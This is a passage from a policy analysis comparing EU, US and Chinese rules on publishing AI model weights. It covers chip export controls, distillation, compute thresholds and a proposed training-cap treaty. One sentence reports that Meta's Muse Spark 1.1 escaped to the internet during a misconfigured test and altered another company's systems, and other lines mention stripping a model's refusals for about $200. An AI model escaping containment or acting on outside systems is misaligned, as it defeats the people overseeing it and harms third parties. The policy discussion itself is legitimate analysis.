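Deadlines are the hardest of these protections to apply to weights. Under *Freedman*, an official who runs out of time has to let the film be shown, and a mistake there does little lasting harm. With a dangerous model, the official would be allowing a release that could not be reversed. The 11 days' notice that Moonshot gave with Kimi K3 was enough only for a preliminary assessment. A workable scheme would probably have to make developers submit a model for testing well before they planned to publish it.

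## Rules on releasing model weights in the EU, the United States and China

The European Union, the United States and China all have written rules that affect the release of model weights, but none makes developers wait for an official safety test before publishing them. The premise about dispersion should be weakest at release, because until then a single known firm usually holds the only copy of the weights. If governments can't influence that firm, the reason must be something other than a lack of anyone to regulate.

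### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to any "provider" that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public site for download counts as putting it on the market. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

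Providers must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use.

According to the guidelines, an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, without banning commercial use or requiring a separate deal for companies above a certain size. Llama 3.1 does not qualify because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million users to make a separate deal. Charging for a model also disqualifies it.

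So does "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If a developer plans to publish the weights, protecting them against theft can matter only until publication.

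Anyone can estimate which models cross the compute threshold, because training takes about six FLOP for each parameter a model uses on each token. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which lowers the total. The table applies this rule of thumb to figures that Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot published.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
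|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Only Llama is above the EU's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold amount of compute. It is the base model of R1, which was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. But officials have to notice the model first, and if it is open-weight, they will often do so only after publication.

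### Modified models and the Commission's powers

Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes an open model can also become a provider, but only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. If the person fine-tuning can't find out the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

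Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to triggering duties under this part of the Act. This spares the makers of Qwen's 150,000 derivatives a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a person who spends $200 removing a model's refusals has no such duties. Other rules, such as the ban on nudification tools, may still apply to what that person makes.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, the ceiling would be €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

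The power to recall a model comes from product law and is of little use once people have downloaded the weights. Early notice to the Commission is more useful, since a provider may have to report a large model while it is still in training. But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a release. The developer decides whether it has reduced the risks enough, and officials can object.

### American rules that leave out published weights

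In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, reported on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

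Under the exemption, a laboratory would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them for the whole world. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop rivals from acquiring secrets, since published weights aren't secret, but it is backwards if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Under the statute, deploying a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer that has used more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on a new model by the time the model is deployed. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

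California officials cannot stop the release, however, and few open models seem likely to reach the compute threshold soon. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the largest training run in the table above, used less than 40% of that much compute. If Z.ai ever crossed the threshold, the heavier duties would probably still not apply unless its revenue had grown almost fivefold.

The federal government's reviews concentrate on closed models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that lets officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. MacCarthy reports that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new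 industry group, the Little Tech Association. The government has disclosed too little for outsiders to confirm this.

MacCarthy's best example against the exclusion is a pair of Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test that a contractor had misconfigured, and then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to customers. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the programme does exclude open weights, Meta would avoid a review of Muse Spark 1.2 by publishing its weights, even though it could never withdraw them.

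Defenders of the exclusion can reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a closed model's developer can at least watch for such attempts. A better answer is that officials should test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

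### The threat to put developers on the Entity List

In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. According to MacCarthy, this was to be retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. One available tool was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence.

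A listing would do little to control what a Chinese firm releases. The department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and the company later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The list restricts what Americans send to the firm, not what they download from it, so an American startup can still download GLM-5.3 without breaking the rule. A listing can make it harder for the firm to buy American chips, and it may scare off cautious customers.

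The US government had not settled on an approach by December 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published on 2 December by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two options for US technology controls. The government could bargain with China over them, or it could strictly enforce those on chips and computing power. Rhodium Group thinks something in between is more likely. Until the approach is clearer, an American company that builds on a Chinese model has to plan for a restriction that may never come.

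### China's draft export catalogue

The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to regulate them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. This implied that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

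By then the government was already reconsidering. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing might put export controls on Chinese models, much as the US government had briefly done with Anthropic's models in June. FDD attributes this to worry about the Chinese models' hacking abilities, a concern that conflicted with a strategy of spreading those models abroad.

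On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of those that firms may not export, or may export only with a licence. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26.

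A model could fall under the draft if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. Stan took these criteria from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the threshold of 2 trillion parameters.

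The triggers cover different models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them used for each token, on 40 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the limit on computation, but the model is over the limit on size. Kimi K3 is also over the size limit. A developer could avoid that limit by keeping the model to 1.9 trillion parameters, but the model would still be covered if it was good enough to rank in the top ten.

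Of the three, only the ranking won't go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but it is also the hardest to apply. Somebody has to choose a test, and Kimi K3's rank varied between tests. A developer can't know its model's rank until the model is finished, and the rank falls whenever a rival releases a better one.

In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised to remove technologies from China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports once they were no longer advanced. A model would then lose its restrictions because other models had overtaken it, even if it was still as useful to criminals. Judging releases by marginal risk has the same weakness.

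### Training data, agents and hacking tools

Other parts of the draft depend on the data a model was trained on or the model's purpose. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) explains that firms could not export a model of any size trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Chinese law uses both terms for data whose exposure could harm national security or the wider public interest, and core data is the more sensitive category. Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on, so officials would probably have to rely on the developer's records.

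The draft would require a licence for agents above a certain level of performance. It would prohibit the export of agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It also lists chip design and the fast links between chips in a large cluster.

The draft's items on hacking come closest to a rule about danger. They would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report on the ministry's explanation for the news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) write that officials feared such tools could be used against critical infrastructure or reach malicious non-state groups.

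It is unclear whether these technologies include general models such as GLM-5.3, which can find flaws and build working attacks but can also do everyday tasks such as writing a speech. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), published six days after the draft, describes the model as downloadable. If the items cover only specialised hacking programs, they exclude the kind of model that worried foreign testers most, but if they also cover general models, China would have to prohibit the export of some of its best ones.

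### What the draft leaves free

Chinese companies could keep selling access to restricted models. Xie and Huang report that the controls would not cover use through a website, an app or a programming interface, or small versions that run on a customer's own device. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, though a firm using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

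Firms would also get an automatic licence to publish weights, and the ministry says this licence would generally take effect as soon as a firm files the paperwork. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, so no one would need permission to share Kimi K3.

China's draft, like the American framework of January 2025, therefore restricts private transfers of weights more tightly than publication. Under the draft, Moonshot might have to wait for officials to approve a private installation for one bank in Jakarta, but it could publish the same weights to everybody almost at once. Both governments set out to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals, then exempted open releases because they thought they gained from them.

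The exception may have limits. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who helped assess the draft, as saying that firms may not export prohibited technologies. An automatic licence for publishing therefore presumably wouldn't help a developer that had trained its model on core data, though the public explanations don't make this clear.

### How registration has worked so far

The catalogue was a draft, but from the day of the announcement, firms had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any listed technology. This duty lasts until a final version takes effect. It applies when a firm transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Firms with exports already under way also had to register.

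The form was evidently designed for ordinary sales. It has questions about who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A firm that publishes weights on the internet has no particular recipient and charges nothing.

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed their registration and then published models and licensed them abroad. Stan's headline describes the firms as "cleared", and the English translation quoted there says they obtained rights, but the Chinese original says only that they registered and went ahead. The difference matters because the announcement tells firms to register before exporting and doesn't mention approval. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the account rests on a source close to the state.

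Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, which would leave the registration duty in force. Releases continued in the meantime. On 21 November, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. The model is well over the draft's size limit. The Communist Party-run newspaper treated the release as a national success and did not mention the catalogue.

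### Whether Beijing could refuse a release

This is encouraging but incomplete evidence that a state can govern what its own firms publish. China's ministries identified the relevant technologies, consulted the leading companies, and imposed a duty that took effect the same day. If Yuyuan Tantian is right, two of the main developers complied within a week. The ministries did not have to trace thousands of anonymous programmers, because the important models came from a handful of companies with offices in China.

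But a state governs publication in the fuller sense only if it can refuse permission, and there is no public case of Beijing using the new procedure to refuse anything. Registration is a small burden, so compliance with it is weak evidence of how firms would react to a ban on their main product. Better evidence would be a case in which a Chinese company wanted to publish a finished model but withheld it on the government's instructions.

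An older case suggests the catalogue can be a serious obstacle. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue. ByteDance promised to comply, which meant it could not sell the app's algorithm without the Chinese government's permission. The sale then stalled, though it also faced problems in American courts. TikTok's algorithm was secret, and Kimi's weights are also secret until Moonshot uploads them.

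The Chinese government has good reasons to allow open releases. Webster points out that they have led companies around the world to use Chinese technology and helped startups attract investors and staff. They also suit firms with few chips, which struggle to serve customers while training the next model. People's Daily cites government figures of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November and had ranked first for 29 weeks.

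Webster doubted the common expectation that the party would clamp down once open models started helping dissidents. People in China have to identify themselves to use the platforms that reach large audiences, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a dissident with a powerful model would still be easy to trace. Webster thought hacking against Chinese interests was a more plausible trigger, and the draft's items on malicious code fit that prediction.

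If Beijing decided to restrict open releases, it would not need a new law. Officials could stop automatically licensing releases above a certain level and review them instead. Because the ministry's test is whether technology leaves China, a firm might try to avoid review by training abroad, but its engineers and much of its code would probably still be in China.

Cooperation between Washington and Beijing, on which MacCarthy relies, looks less far-fetched than it did in August, now that both governments have expressed the same fear about hacking tools. MacCarthy argues that the United States weakens its position by leaving open models out of its reviews. If every model had to pass a review before American companies could use it, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to want an agreement.

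### Tying release to tested danger

Most of the triggers in these rules are based on a model's size, the computation it took or its ranking. A regulator can check some of these early, but they are poor guides to what a model could do if misused. Özcan and colleagues would instead base decisions about release on testing. Their report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe.

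Özcan and colleagues object to the present arrangement because each company sets its own standard. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks didn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

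Özcan and colleagues want government institutes such as the UK's AISI to set the thresholds and publish their methods. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that makes precise claims about a model and backs each one with evidence. Formal international standards would be better, but they take too long to write, so the institutes would have to start without them. The institutes also have different priorities. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, Britain's concentrated on frontier models, Singapore's seemed to focus more on particular applications, and the future of the American one was uncertain.

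A regulator could use AISI's simulated company network to define the tiers. A developer could publish a model freely if, after hostile fine-tuning, it never got past the early steps of the attack. A model that completed most of the steps might go to vetted researchers first, with a delay before full release. One that regularly completed the attack would be available only through the developer's own service until defences improved. The regulator would need similar tests for biology and other dangers, and a model's worst result would decide its tier.

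How such a scheme works depends on who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues would allow a model's weights to be released only when there is credible evidence that its developer can reduce the risks. A strict reading of this condition could keep every frontier model closed, because no test can prove a model safe. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a finding that a competent team with a fixed budget failed to raise the model to a defined level of danger.

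Developers would also have to do far more testing. RAND, an American research organisation, found in May 2026 that only one of 37 families of open models met all of its evaluation criteria. This suggests that voluntary testing falls far short of what a tiered scheme would need, and that a law requiring such testing would affect almost every open developer. It doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

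A regulator knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. Officials can therefore use a compute threshold to decide which developers to contact, and tests to decide what happens to the finished model. The AI Act already partly does this by requiring developers to notify the Commission of any model above 10^25 FLOP and to test it. To create a tiered scheme, a parliament would have to add a fixed period for independent testing before release and a power to refuse release.

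That power would do much less good in Europe alone, because Moonshot could publish an equally capable model a month later. The tiers would also have to apply in China, where firms must already file before they release a listed technology. The Chinese government could require them to submit the model with the filing.

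## Controlling chips and computing power

The US government can make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips for its next model, even though it can't make the company submit a finished one for testing. Until a model is trained, there is no file to copy, and training it takes a large number of accelerators and the electricity to run them for weeks or months.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

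*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power depends on scarce physical goods. Officials can detect a large training run from its buildings and power use, and can measure it in chips or in FLOP. They can also restrict who gets chips, because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a research paper.

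Few companies supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

It is harder to find out what people do with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. The EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own figures. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would help, but it would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

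Export controls avoid part of this problem. A government that limits who gets the chips doesn't need to know what every chip is doing.

### The rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries, which the rules did not clearly forbid. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

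The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), described the purpose of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 as preventing firms from using remote access to get around the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips a data centre already has, if it later starts to use them this way. Existing services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

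"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore around 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

Even 750 H100s could train Kimi K2 in just under four months if they ran at 40% of their top speed. At that rate they would do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, and Kimi K2 took an estimated 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would constrain developers more if they trained a larger model, and they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

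A firm might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as a unit, so this shouldn't work for a single training run. It could still work for separate experiments, and officials would struggle to notice the links if the sites exchanged little data.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. But it formally abolishes most of the January 2025 framework, including the export category for closed models' weights, which was the US government's only standing control on trained models.

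Chinese companies expected restrictions because a scandal at Nvidia had made them likely. A week before the rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that firms were hurrying to rent chips abroad. After the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four of the five countries, according to the Financial Times, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. Both reports come second-hand from Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026).

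### What has slowed Chinese developers

The most detailed account of the effects on open developers is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It relies on unnamed people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot, who describe obstacles from both the new rule and American laboratories' efforts to stop Chinese firms from distilling American models. The table separates the two obstacles and adds what Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November, as reported in *小微日活3000万* by 卫夕指北 (2026).

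| Developer | Delay | Reported cause | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November release date | Partly defences against distillation | Had happened |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The US rule | Possible |
| Moonshot | Slower work on new models | Defences against distillation | Had happened |
| Moonshot | Time between major releases grows from six months to a year or more | Losing all overseas computing power | Possible |
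| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model takes longer | The US rule | Expected |

The delays that had already happened were blamed on the defences, while the rule was only forecast to cause delays. This fits the dates, since the rule began on 19 November and could hardly have held up much of the training for a model due that month.

An anonymous source at a Chinese laboratory might exaggerate the harm from the rule to excuse a late model or to encourage opposition to it. The source who blamed the defences against distillation is a little more believable, because it is embarrassing for a developer to admit that it depends on answers from its rivals' models.

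Lau's statement is better evidence about the rule because he made it publicly to Tencent's investors. He said that training would suffer but running models for customers was unaffected for now. Tencent has published the weights of earlier Hunyuan models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

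Moonshot's forecast describes the worst case, a complete loss of overseas computing power. The rule is less strict, since it lets data centres serve Chinese customers below the limit and allows larger ones to apply for licences. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

If the worst case did happen, governments and security teams would have more time to prepare for each new ability, unless another open developer filled the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models at its release. If every major Moonshot model starts two months behind and a new one comes out every six months, the latest model is eight months behind by the time its successor arrives. If a new one comes out every twelve months, the latest model is 14 months behind by then.

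### Learning from closed models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is one reason open developers can stay so close behind the most advanced models with fewer chips. Recording the steps the stronger model took to reach an answer is especially useful, because the new model can learn a method that its developer would otherwise have had to find through expensive trial and error.

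Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Moonshot had said in July that Kimi K3's performance came from the company's own design improvements, and had denied that it came from distillation. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check either company's account.

Even on Anthropic's figures, distillation would not replace ordinary training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The developer still has to pay for a base model. Distillation mostly saves work in the later stages, when the developer teaches that model to reason, write code and use tools.

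Closed laboratories can make it harder to extract their models' reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a measure Anthropic introduced in October that prevents users from doing this by altering a conversation's history. Such defences give private companies some control over open development and may already have delayed GLM-5.5.

A developer that is blocked from copying one model can switch to another. According to Constantin, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If all four companies blocked it, Moonshot could use a strong open-weight model instead, such as Amazon's Ergo. Nobody could stop that, because Moonshot would run the model on its own machines. Each powerful model that an American company publishes therefore makes the defences around closed models less useful.

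### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

How soon a compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The range of plausible values was wide.

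Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and efficiency then improves threefold every year. The table's middle column shows how much computation the original methods would have needed to match a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how far the legislature would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the original ability.

| Years after the law | Original computation needed to match a new 10^25 FLOP model | Threshold that still catches the original ability |
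|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could stay just under the threshold with a model as good as one that would once have needed 27 times as much computing power. Lowering the threshold to catch the same abilities would mean covering many more people every year. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million. A run 27 times smaller, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, costs less than $800,000, which a small startup or a well-funded university group could afford.

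The largest developers use more computation each year, so more of their models cross a fixed threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this is why some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Raising it would spare companies paperwork but would also exempt increasingly capable models.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This number measures what people pay to run a model, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and smaller models, so it would be a mistake to put it straight into the table. The estimate is more relevant to controls on use, since an ability that needs a rented cluster this year may soon need only one machine.

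When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it said that a new design let a model with 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, the memory needed for the same performance, at four bits per parameter, falls from at least 1,000 gigabytes to 375, which fits in a single server with eight ordinary accelerators. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less computation to train. A design that uses each weight several times per token, for example, saves memory but may not save computation. Z.ai also made the claim when its flagship was late and it needed something to show investors.

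Chips still matter as algorithms become more efficient, because developers with the most chips can use the same discoveries, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A better algorithm lets more people match existing capabilities, but it also lets the richest laboratories reach new ones first. Controlling chips therefore mainly delays other developers rather than excluding them.

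At threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computation would need about two years to catch up with any given model. By most measurements, the best open developers catch up in a few months, so they either have more than a tenth as much computation or make up the difference in other ways, probably including distillation.

### Chinese chips

American control also depends on China continuing to need American technology. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive called the company's Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

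For now, China's own chips don't seem to be enough. Yam News reports that domestic supply could not make up for what Moonshot stood to lose overseas. Without ASML's most advanced machines, China's factories struggle to produce the best chips in large numbers. In Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Lau predicts that the US embargo will slow AI down but that the domestic supply chain will catch up. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) similarly cites experts who say the restrictions reduce access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips.

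A successful Chinese chip industry would end much of Washington's influence over Chinese developers, but Beijing could still regulate them. Their data centres would still be large and use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of them would be in China, where the government could inspect them, ration their chips or switch them off. The American rule pushes Chinese developers to move training back to China, which might make limits easier to enforce if the two governments ever agreed on them.

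### A treaty to cap training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It assumes that the United States and China could agree to lead a coalition that would track AI chips and inspect how people used them. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to stop its development until people know how to make it safe.

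The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could check it.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the rule on declaring runs, but would have great difficulty secretly training a banned model. To stop better algorithms from undermining the limits, the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and into training on scattered or consumer hardware.

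Such a treaty would end open development as it exists today. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about three times the permitted training compute, so nobody could legally train comparable models again, open or closed. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. People could keep using existing models, but anyone running Kimi K3 on 24 H100s would need to register the machines.

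Safety research would be affected too. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the team would have had to declare every run, which would probably be a nuisance but not an obstacle. The limits on research would be a greater burden, because much open AI work consists of publishing better methods. These limits would also be harder to defend in American courts than rules on weights, because a paper that explains an algorithm is clearly speech, while lawyers disagree about whether a file of weights is.

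Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that advances in how people develop AI could make it less effective. Their proposal still shows what prevention would take. Governments would have to control hardware, computation and some ideas at the same time, in every country able to train a large model.

### Whether this means governing all computing

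Critics of this approach object that an AI chip is just a fast computer. The writer Cory Doctorow made the general argument in a 2011 talk about copy protection, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones a government dislikes, and that the nearest substitute is a computer that spies on its owner. Applied to AI, this implies that a government trying to stop forbidden training must eventually watch or restrict computing of every kind, including scientific simulations, film effects and games.

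The objection is weak against the November rule, because very few customers rent 750 H100s and a government can require licences at that scale without inspecting anyone's laptop. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommended leaving small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

It is much stronger against limits as low as the treaty's. Seven B200s are nearly equal to 16 H100s, so one standard server with eight B200s would need registration. If the treaty counted gaming hardware, about 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards would also need registration, going by the processing measure in the US rule. A large gaming café might own that many. A single card is less of a worry, because it would take more than two years to reach even the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP.

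The strength of the critics' case therefore depends on the government's goal. A government that wants to delay the next frontier model by some months needs to watch only a small number of large data centres. If it wanted to keep a given ability out of everyone's hands permanently, it would have to lower its limits every time algorithms improved, and after enough years it would be regulating ordinary computers.

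## Training models over the internet without a data centre

Regulators can control AI development by monitoring large data centres only while developers need them. If enough people pooled chips they already own, inspectors would have no building to visit and no single customer to question. Several startups are trying to make this possible and have trained working models over the internet. Whether their methods could stop regulators from controlling AI development through computing power depends on how well training works over slow connections and how many chips people will contribute.

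### The bandwidth problem

The simplest way to split a training run across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each machine calculates how its weights should change to predict its batch better. This set of changes, called the gradient, contains one number for every weight. The machines average their gradients, apply the result to every copy and start on new batches.

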